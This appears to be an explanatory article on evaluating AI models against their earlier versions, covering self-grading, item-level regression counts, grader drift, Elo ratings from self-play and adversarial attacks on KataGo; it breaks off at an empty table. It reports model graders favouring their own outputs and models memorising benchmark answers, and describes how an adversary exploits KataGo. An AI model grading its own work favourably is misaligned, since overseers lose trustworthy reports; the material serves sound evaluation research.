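# Evaluating AI systems against their own earlier outputs: what self-grading can show and how it goes wrong

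## What it means to score a model against itself

Evaluating an AI model means giving it tasks, collecting what it produces and scoring the results. Most models evaluated today are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write text, computer code and other documents on request. Developers release successive versions of a model and save many more during development. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google Cloud's *Generative AI glossary* also uses the word more loosely, for a specific version of Gemini, Google's family of models. Anyone who keeps an old checkpoint can run it again on the same tasks as its successors.

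The standard tool of evaluation is the *external benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with its own scoring rule, whose makers worked independently of the model under test. Developers also score models against themselves, which can mean comparing a new release with the previous one, checking an answer against the model's other answers to the same question, or having the model mark its own work. These methods can produce very different evidence. A panel of doctors preferring a model's answers to its predecessor's, for example, is very different evidence from a model giving itself nine out of ten. The two cases differ in what the new output is compared with and who assigns the score, which people often conflate.

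### The reference and the grader

The *reference* is what the evaluator compares a new output with. It may be a human's answer, another model's answer, the model's own earlier answer, or an *answer key*, meaning answers or tests known to be right independently of the model under test (many papers write "ground truth"). The *grader* is the program, person or model that assigns the score. Papers usually call a model that grades a "judge", and Google calls it an "autorater". In *self-grading*, the grader is the same model that produced the output, or a closely related one.

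*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) uses a notation that separates the two choices. *J* is the grader and *a* is the output. *J*(*a*) is a score for the output alone, *J*(*a*, *r*) is a score given with a reference answer *r* in view, and *J*(*a*, *b*) is a preference between *a* and another output *b*. For *J*(*a*), a model grader has only its instructions and its own standard for a good answer to go on. The notation doesn't specify the grader. *J* may or may not be the model that wrote *a*, and *b* may or may not come from that model's previous version, so there are four arrangements.

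| | The model itself grades | Someone or something else grades |
|---|---|---|
| **The reference is the model's own output** | A writing assistant drafts an email twice and picks the draft it rates higher. | A customer-service team reads unlabelled replies from last year's version and this year's and picks the better ones. |
| **The reference comes from outside** | A model marks its own algebra with the textbook's solutions beside it. | A program checks a model's multiple-choice answers against an answer key. |

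One project can use several of these at once. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In the main evaluation, experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional, so both the reference and the grader were human. The researchers also built an automatic grader on GPT-5, an OpenAI model. When it compares GPT-5's work with the professional's, the reference is still human, but the grader is built on the model being graded. To try to improve GPT-5's results, the researchers also had it produce four candidates per task and had a GPT-5 grader choose among them, which is self-grading with no outside reference or grader. Human experts then measured the combined gain from this and the other improvements.

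Patwardhan and colleagues compared models' work with professionals' work, counting a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They defined agreement as one minus the difference between two graders' scores. Their automatic grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Neither figure is high, since two graders choosing at random between win and loss would reach 50%. Agreement is lower for capable models, even between humans, because the models' work is harder to tell from the professional's. But the automatic grader came closest to the human level on models from other developers and did worse on OpenAI's stronger models. The GDPval team connect this with self-preference, a grader's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others.

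Comparison with one's own past, on the other hand, need not involve any self-grading. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, describe how this works during reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which scores on a model's outputs steer its next update. Evaluators test a candidate checkpoint and a reference version under matched conditions. If they accept the candidate, it can become the reference for the next round. The conditions have to match because scores on reasoning tasks move with the sampling settings, the format of the prompt and the software. A test program can do all the grading in such a routine, and then the model has no say in its own marks. Strictly speaking there are two references at work here, the answer key for each single answer and the old version for the change. (The comparison has to go item by item, since an average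 can rise while the new version loses answers that the old one had right.)

Last year's version of a model can also grade this year's output, which still counts as self-grading because the two versions are closely related. It is less clear how distant a model must be before it no longer counts as a relative. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat models in the same named family as relatives, such as the larger and smaller versions of Google's Gemma 3. They add that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on one another's outputs, and that there is no settled way to measure this. A model from another company is therefore a more independent grader than the model itself, but perhaps not a fully independent one.

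### Choosing, scoring and ticking off

Any grader can choose between two outputs, score a single output, or check an output against a list of criteria.

Pairwise comparison, or choosing the better of two outputs, is the easiest task for a grader because it doesn't require deciding what a score such as seven out of ten means. *WorkFactory* (2026) uses a model grader to choose which of two blinded submissions better fulfils a professional task, with instructions not to guess identities from style or filenames and not to favour a submission for its position. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested for position bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by giving model graders pairs of very similar answers and then swapping the order. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three graders, returned the same verdict in only 65% of cases with the standard prompt. Their remedy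 was to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won twice, which is safer than relying on the grader to follow an instruction. Human graders may also be able to identify the models in a blind comparison. The GDPval team warn that experts could have recognised some models by their habits, such as OpenAI's em dashes, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Pairwise comparison also gets expensive as versions accumulate, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of versions, and ten versions already make 45 pairs.

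Scoring outputs individually takes fewer judgements than comparing them in pairs, since each output needs only one. A typical prompt, printed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has the grader give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Zheng and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this method: a single score may miss small differences between two answers, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences do when the grader model changes. The second weakness is serious in comparisons over time. If last year's grader gave the old version a 7 and this year's grader gives the new version an 8, the difference may lie entirely in the graders. The only fix is to have one grader score both sets of outputs.

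Grading with a rubric, or list of criteria, breaks the judgement into yes-or-no questions. A program can answer some of these, such as whether a response obeys the instruction "no commas" in IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. Others require judgement. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 cases and 48,562 criteria, which range from accuracy to tone. Some of them deduct points when an answer meets them. Unlike a preference or a single score, a rubric shows where an answer failed. However, it cannot reward a strength that its writers forgot to list, and yes-or-no questions do not by themselves eliminate self-preference.

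Any of the three formats can be used with or without a reference answer, and on questions with a right answer the reference can matter more than the format. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a grader on ten maths questions, showing it the answers to each in both orders. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 judgements. That fell to 6 when the prompt had it reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. Twenty judgements by a model from 2023 are weak evidence of how often graders make this mistake today. GPT-4 even failed to grade an elementary problem correctly that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it.

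### What an external benchmark fixes

With an external benchmark, the developer makes neither choice. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests, describes the rules in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model must submit a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Epoch AI also fixes the prompt, the tools and the amount of text the model may use, and it keeps all but twelve of the 338 problems private. No model influences what counts as correct, so scores for different companies' models are on the same scale, and a third party can check them.

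Comparing a model with its earlier version shows the direction and size of the change, but doesn't place the model on a common scale with other models. Suppose developer A's new model wins 70% of its comparisons with the previous version, and developer B's wins 55%. If the graders and tasks were alike, A's model improved more. It may still be the worse model, since A may have started far behind, and both models may still be bad at the job. The result may be enough for a developer deciding whether to ship an update, but it doesn't help a customer choose between companies.

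In practice, scores on the same benchmark are not always directly comparable. According to its results page for the coding benchmark *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded the software around the model in February 2026. A developer that runs all 500 with its own software is measuring something slightly different. Benchmarks also vary in how independent they are of the developers whose models they test. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

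### Why evaluators look beyond benchmarks

One reason is that benchmarks become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are close to the highest observed. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error (the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce) and call the result *R*. Their index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which means the gap between first and fifth place was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

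That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues treated test size. They counted a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so that very large tests would not dominate. For example, a 400-item test with a top score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 88% has an index of 0.96 (very high saturation) when counted as 20 items, but 0.44 (moderate) when counted as 400. When they redid the analysis with the full *n*, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and probably too high. They also found that keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to be likely to reveal one.

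Benchmarks also contain faulty problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real bug reports for open-source software, and a model solves one if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI, which produced the Verified set, gave it up in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. These 138 problems were the most likely to be faulty, so the rate does not carry over to the other 362. Still, the flawed ones amount to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A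 model that failed exactly those would score 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the official repairs or problem texts from memory, so the score partly measured exposure to the test. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. Some of these faults raise scores, because the tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. Epoch AI had to deal with errors in 42% of the problems when it revised FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in June 2026. Scoring a model against its earlier version on the same faulty items doesn't fix these problems, and a new version that has memorised more of the answers will still look like an improvement.

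The remaining reason is that much real work has no answer key. Zheng and colleagues faced this difficulty in 2023 with ordinary chat, where most questions are open-ended and it is extremely hard to write a program that scores the replies by rule. The deliverables in GDPval include slide decks, spreadsheets and design files, which experts judge on structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons per task for each model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so every model tested required roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, or a working year. That much work makes an automatic grader appealing. Patwardhan and colleagues offer one to the public but do not consider it a full substitute for the experts, and they marked 12 of the 220 tasks as beyond its abilities, including software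 tasks in languages it could not run.

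## Comparing a new version with the old one, item by item

When a program can check the answers, comparing two versions takes little more work than running the model. The evaluator first chooses a set of tasks and an outside rule for grading them, and keeps both the same between versions. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends such "golden query sets" for products like clinical research software. A model provider's update can change how such a product behaves even if the product's own code hasn't changed.

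The evaluator stores the old version's outputs in full, with the prompt, sampling settings, tools, length limit and software that produced them. The evaluator then runs the new version on the same tasks under the same settings and applies the same grading rule to both sets of outputs. Each item falls into one of four groups: *kept* (both versions right), *gained* (only the new version right), *lost* (only the old version right) and *never solved* (neither right). A lost item is a *regression*, which many papers call a "negative flip", a term that Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*.

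Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 items right and the new one gets 840.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 740 kept | 60 lost | 800 |
| **Old version wrong** | 100 gained | 100 never solved | 200 |
| **Total** | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Suppose a new version raises the score on 1,000 questions from 80% to 84%, but 60 of the 800 answers that used to be right (7.5%) are now wrong. The average doesn't show these losses because it changes only by the difference between gains and losses. A new version with 40 gains and no losses would also score 84%, and so would one with 200 gains and 160 losses. These three updates would be very different for a customer whose work depends on the old right answers.

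Published loss rates use two different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide the lost items by all items, which gives 6% in the example. Others divide by the items that the old version got right, which gives 7.5%. The gap is wider when the old version was weak. If it had got only 200 items right, 60 losses would be 6% of all items but 30% of the items it got right.

### Testing the difference

McNemar's test can show whether luck is a plausible explanation for this table. If the two versions were equally good, each changed item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the 160 changed items would split roughly 80 to 80. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from even. With *b* gains and *c* losses, it is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), the form that *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to the same prompts in Chinese and English. Here it is 40² / 160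 = 10. Under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the p-value is about 0.002, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The calculation leaves out the 840 items on which the versions agree, since they carry no information about a difference. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious form that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. This only lowers the statistic from 10 to 9.5 in the example, but with 8 gains and 2 losses it raises the p-value from 0.06 to 0.11.

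The two averages alone would give much weaker evidence. If they are treated as coming from unrelated samples, 80% and 84% differ by 4 points with a standard error of 1.7 points, and the p-value is about 0.02. The paired standard error is 1.3 points. It is smaller because, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is large when both versions succeed on the same easy items and fail on the same hard ones. The extra precision requires only keeping the item-level results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors whenever two models answer the same questions.

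Both calculations assume that the items are independent, but questions about the same document are not independent, and neither are rewordings of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles rewordings by resampling whole questions, with all their variants, when it estimates uncertainty.

The 60 losses still matter when the p-value is low, because McNemar's test checks only whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. With 80 gains and 80 losses, the statistic would be zero even though the results had changed on 16% of the items.

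### Running the old version against itself

Some of the 160 changes may have nothing to do with the update. A language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. If its chance of success on an item is *p*, two runs will give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* = 0.9. The evaluator therefore has to run the old version at least twice and count how many results change without an update.

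Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, which removes the deliberate randomness but not all of the noise. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small open model, Qwen3 4B, on 3,380 items from five benchmarks at temperature zero. Restarting the software changed 24.56% of the texts and flipped 1.38% of the grades. Sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.72% of the grades. These changes come from rounding. A server processes many requests together, and the other requests in the batch affect the order in which it adds numbers. A different order can round differently, and that small difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. In one school maths problem, the text matched the earlier run for its first 46%, then gained one extra word, and the calculation ended at 13 instead of the correct 26. When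 Rane switched to slower software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, no grades flipped.

Rane's other result shows that many individual grades can change while the average stays almost the same. Storing the model's working memory of the text at lower precision (a common way to save space) flipped 3.36% of the grades, about twice the noise. Relative to one of the earlier runs, 63 items went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.93. A team that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the change had no effect.

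Noise can be higher with models that evaluators reach over the internet. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports two runs of the same models on the same questions, in which 221 of 4,116 grades flipped, or 5.37%. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, so one model's noise level is a poor guide to another's. (Two runs also can't distinguish ordinary noise from a bad hour at the provider.)

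In the worked example, if the old version flips 1.7% of items against itself, chance accounts for roughly 17 of the 160 changes, including eight or nine of the 60 losses. At 5.4%, chance would account for about 54 changes, including 27 losses, which is nearly half of them. These figures are rough because the new version has its own noise, which may be higher or lower.

One repeat is not enough to estimate the noise. Rane's three restarts gave three pairs of runs, which differed on between 25 and 62 items. When he used the pair with the fewest differences as the noise estimate, his acceptance rule rejected an unchanged setup. He recommends running the old version at least three times, with the requests in a different order in some of the runs.

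Repeated runs can also show which items have really changed. Cacioli (*Beyond the Mean*, 2026) asked each version 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the share of right answers per question. He counted a change as reliable if it was more than 1.96 times its estimated standard error. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, in versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but while 306 questions became reliably better, 254 became reliably worse. His threshold is lenient, since a change of two answers in ten can be enough to pass it, but the median change among these questions was nine answers in ten, which is too large to be sampling noise.

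Cacioli also compared the ten-sample results with single runs at temperature zero for a second pair, Llama 3 and 3.1. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, of which repeated sampling confirmed 246, and missed another 179 whose success rate had shifted. Single runs thus seem good enough for a rough count but poor at identifying which questions a team should worry about. Cacioli's counts of gains and losses for the Llama pair are inconsistent, so the Qwen pair is a safer source for the split between better and worse.

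### How many items real updates lose

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares six pairs of successive open models on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. Each version answered each item once at temperature zero. The five rows below come from the paper's results, and the denominator in the last column is the number of items the old version got right.

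| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Old version right | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 657 | 32 | 4.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | GPQA (multiple choice) | +7.6 | 127 | 60 | 47.2% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (competition maths) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 | 55.2% |

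The first two rows show the same update with similar gains on both benchmarks, but the share lost is eleven times higher on one. In the last row, accuracy went up even though more than half of the old right answers were lost. One question Qwen3 lost was about the loudest animal on Earth. The old version gave the benchmark's answer, blue whale, and the new one answered howler monkey.

Not all of these losses reflect lost ability. Accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old version's right answers there were probably lucky, and there is no reason to expect a new version to repeat them. Running the old version against itself at temperature zero would not reveal this, because it would mostly repeat its guesses. When the old version is weak, this is a reason to sample at a higher temperature, as Cacioli did. The models are also small by current standards, at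 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all date from 2023 to 2025. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same pattern, with loss rates above 60% in some updates and more losses where the overall gain was small.

Sheng and Lu mainly aimed to predict which items an update would lose, without using the answer key. One signal they tested was confidence, the probability the new model gave to its own answer. Others measured how far the two versions' probabilities had drifted apart on the same text. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a lost item as riskier than a kept one, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.57 to 0.68 on competition maths, where the drift signals improved on it for three of five updates. The drift signals helped most often on code, but no signal was best across all tasks or all updates.

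Even the good scores came from an easier problem than the one a developer faces, because they cover only items that the old version got right, and in ordinary use nobody knows which those are. On the full set of MMLU-Pro questions, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version, in three cases. Only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (three problems) on a 164-problem coding test, and they had picked the signal after seeing the results. For now, developers still seem to need to run the frozen set.

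### What to grade besides correctness

An update can also make a model worse in ways that a test of correctness doesn't detect. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) built a regression test for models that write Python code. The current model and its proposed replacement each write ten solutions to every task in two benchmarks, HumanEval+ (164 algorithmic problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 practical ones). Ordinary software does all the grading. Unit tests check whether the code works. A static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, looks for faults such as syntax errors, missing imports and duplicated code. A profiler measures running time and memory, but only on tasks that both models solve.

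The results depended heavily on the type of fault. When Abbassi and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, the share of incorrect solutions fell by 4 points on HumanEval+ but rose by 12 on BigCodeBench, where missing imports rose by 52 points. Moving from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o mini reduced incorrect solutions on both benchmarks, but the new code ran significantly slower on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks. A version of CodeLlama with extra training on Kotlin, another programming language, made slightly fewer logical errors in Python but 13 points more syntax errors. These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from these numbers. The study's design is still useful because a single pass rate would not have shown most of these changes.

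However, *ReCatcher* compares only time and memory task by task. For correctness and code faults, it subtracts one model's average number of faults from the other's, so a replacement that repairs 100 tasks and breaks 100 others would show no change. A team using this approach should also keep the unit-test result for each task and sort the tasks into the four groups.

### When the grader changes version

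Many tasks need a model as the grader, and developers update those models too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured what happens when a team upgrades the grader but keeps the same prompt. Their graders read a search query and a passage and rated the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The researchers compared these ratings with human ratings from two years of a public search competition. They tested successive versions of Google, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama models with two prompts. The grader rates the passage directly under the UMBRELA prompt, while under EXAM it scores how well the passage answers a fixed list of questions, and the rating is derived from those scores.

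Newer versions were not reliably better graders. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human rating exactly on 56% of the 2019 passages and 60% of the 2020 ones, while GPT-5 Mini did so on only 36% and 39%. With the list of questions, switching to GPT-5 Mini improved agreement in both years. A team therefore could not have predicted the effect of the upgrade from the model's reputation or from someone else's results with another prompt.

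Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% for that upgrade with the direct prompt and describe it as a share of the old version's correct ratings. But they also report that accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, so more than a third of those correct ratings must have been lost, even if the new version gained none. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all ratings, which is close to half of the ratings that GPT-4o Mini got right. Also as a share of all ratings, the regression rate was 22.6% for the upgrade from Qwen 2.5 to 3, 6.7% for Llama 3 to 3.1, and 2.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Llama 3.1 agreed with the human ratings far more often than Llama 3 did, so even an upgrade that clearly helps can get some ratings wrong that the old version got right.

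The smallest of these rates may be mostly noise. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs three times and found that overall agreement hardly changed, but many individual verdicts could have flipped and cancelled out. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four model graders ten times each on identical inputs, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts between runs on one benchmark and 5.3% on another. Across all four graders, the rate ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%, so 2.3% is within the range for an unchanged grader and 28% is far outside it. Most of Gemini's changes averaged out, and it placed the same models at the top every time. But changes don't average out in a list of gained and lost items, and Ayyagari recommends running the grader at least five times.

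These results are another reason to use the same grader for both versions' outputs, whether evaluators count right answers or calculate win rates. The team should record the grader's exact version as well as its prompt, since a provider can release a new version of the grader under the same name.

Providers also withdraw old versions. Ayyagari planned to compare two generations of Gemini Pro as graders but had to drop the plan when the older one disappeared from the platform during his study. This is the main reason to store the old outputs and not only their scores, which are no longer usable in the comparison once the old grader is gone. The team can instead check the new grader against human ratings, as Yu and colleagues advise for every upgrade, and then have it regrade the old and new outputs together.

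### What the comparison adds and what it misses

An item-by-item comparison shows a team which of its existing uses an update would break, which a benchmark score does not. The result in one subject can differ from the overall result. In Cacioli's data, Qwen 3 improved in physics, economics and psychology, but in law it got more questions newly wrong than newly right. A law firm that upgraded because the average rose would have ended up with a worse assistant for legal questions. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of reinforcement-learning operations, also separate the search for harm that capability scores may hide from confirming the gains.

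The four counts treat every item alike, so someone still has to read the lost ones. Sixty misformatted dates may matter less than one wrong dose. It also helps to decide how much loss is acceptable before seeing the results, because a team that wants to ship can easily find reasons to discount the losses afterward. Rane's rule, for example, passes a change if accuracy stays within 1 point and flips beyond noise make up at most 0.5% of all items. With ordinary software and 3,380 items, the rule was inconclusive for five of the seven harmless changes he tested. Small test sets will often be inconclusive under a rule this strict.

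Errors that both versions share do not show up as a change. In the worked example, the table at least shows the 100 items that neither version solved. Errors that the grading rule misses are worse, because the table hides them. If both versions write code with the same security hole and no test covers it, the item counts as kept. Successive versions are especially likely to share such errors because developers often reuse training data and methods. Only a better answer key or a different kind of check will find them.

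The method also tests only the tasks in the frozen set. If the new version has no losses on 100 items, its true loss rate on tasks of the same kind could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The result puts no bound on the loss rate for new kinds of tasks, which users tend to bring to a model as it becomes more capable. A team can add tasks as its product changes, but it then has to run the old version on them too, which it can do only while it still has access to that version.

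## Win rates and ratings against earlier versions

Sorting items into gains and losses requires a rule that marks each output right or wrong, and no such rule exists for chess moves or wedding speeches. An evaluator can still compare two versions directly and report the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that the new version wins. In a game the two versions play each other, and in a writing task a grader picks the better of their two outputs.

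### AlphaGo Zero's gate

A clear example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how DeepMind chose which version to keep. Every 1,000 training steps, a new checkpoint played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Whichever version was kept then generated the games for further training and became the opponent for later checkpoints. The rules of Go determined who won each game, so neither version had to judge the other's play.

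The researchers required a new checkpoint to win 55% of 400 games against the current best "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Between two equally strong players, the standard error of the win rate over 400 games is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points, so 55% is two standard errors above an even result. A checkpoint that was no better than the current best would pass about 2% of the time. That risk is low for a single match, but the shorter of the two training runs had 700,000 steps and about 700 checkpoints. If none of them had been an improvement, about 14 would still have passed. The rule also rejects most small improvements, since a checkpoint that would win 52% of games in the long run passes only about one time in ten.

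AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that the researchers updated continually, always using the latest parameters to generate the next games. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so training evidently did not need the gate. The two programs differed in other ways too, so the match doesn't show whether dropping the gate helped. For chess and shogi, the researchers tested AlphaZero against outside programs that had won computer world championships. It had 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish at chess, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo at shogi.

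### From win rates to ratings

To follow progress over many versions, developers usually convert win rates into *Elo ratings*, a scale that comes from chess. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Turned around, a win rate of *p* corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points, which is 35 points for a win rate of 55%. (The formula printed in the AlphaGo Zero paper has *e* in place of 10, which would make a 200-point gap a 62% win rate. A caption in the same paper gives 75%, so the ratings evidently follow the usual scale.)

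Suppose that ten new versions in a row each beat the one before in 55% of games. Rating gaps add up, so the last is rated 349 points above the original and should beat it in 88% of games. That 88% is calculated without playing the two against each other, and it assumes that strength is a single number, so that a lead over the previous version carries over in full to all the earlier ones.

Even if the assumption holds, errors add up along the chain. A match of 400 games measures a 35-point rating gap with a standard error of about 17 rating points. After ten such matches, the standard error of the total gap is about 55 rating points, and the 95% range for the last version's win rate against the first is 80% to 93%. The measured gaps are probably also too large, because a gate selects checkpoints that were lucky in their match as well as those that are better. A new 400-game match between the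 first and last versions avoids both problems and measures the win rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

Silver and colleagues' ratings for AlphaGo Zero were consistent with the result of a direct match. The final version was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, which was trained partly on human games, was rated 4,858. This difference implies an 87% win rate for AlphaGo Zero, and it won 89 of their 100 games. However, Silver and colleagues had also included matches between earlier AlphaGo programs and two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, in the rating calculation. Without those results, they write, the ratings would have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

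### Beating the last version without making progress

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the single-number assumption can fail. Suppose version 1 plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. Version 2 favours paper to the same degree, version 3 favours scissors, and version 4 favours rock again. If a tie counts as half a win, every version scores 58% against the one before it and would pass AlphaGo Zero's gate. After nine promotions, the ratings imply a 95% win rate over version 1. But version 10 plays exactly like version 1, so the two are evenly matched. Results like these, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are called *intransitive*.

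Version 10 is also as easy to exploit as version 1. An opponent that always plays paper would score 70% against either.

The best evidence that strong Go programs still have this problem comes from attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which, like AlphaGo Zero, learns by playing against itself. Earlier work had given some reason to think that strong programs had overcome it. Silver and colleagues saw AlphaGo Zero improve smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier researchers had warned of, and Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players become more skilled.

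### What self-play missed in KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the *adversary*, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, whereas a program in ordinary self-play learns from the moves of both sides. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the parameters. Because the adversary started from random play, it first faced old, weak checkpoints of KataGo and then stronger ones. The researchers then increased KataGo's *visits*, which measure how much it searches before each move.

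The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

When the researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program, the new adversary found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped,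 but at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

On the Elo scale, a 97.3% win rate would put the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo. But KataGo beats professionals, while the adversary loses even to human amateurs, so no single set of ratings can describe all these results. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

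KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only light search. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developers' own defence, after another year of such training. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The first three rows of the table below are from Wang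 and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

| Version of the Go program | Opponent | Visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
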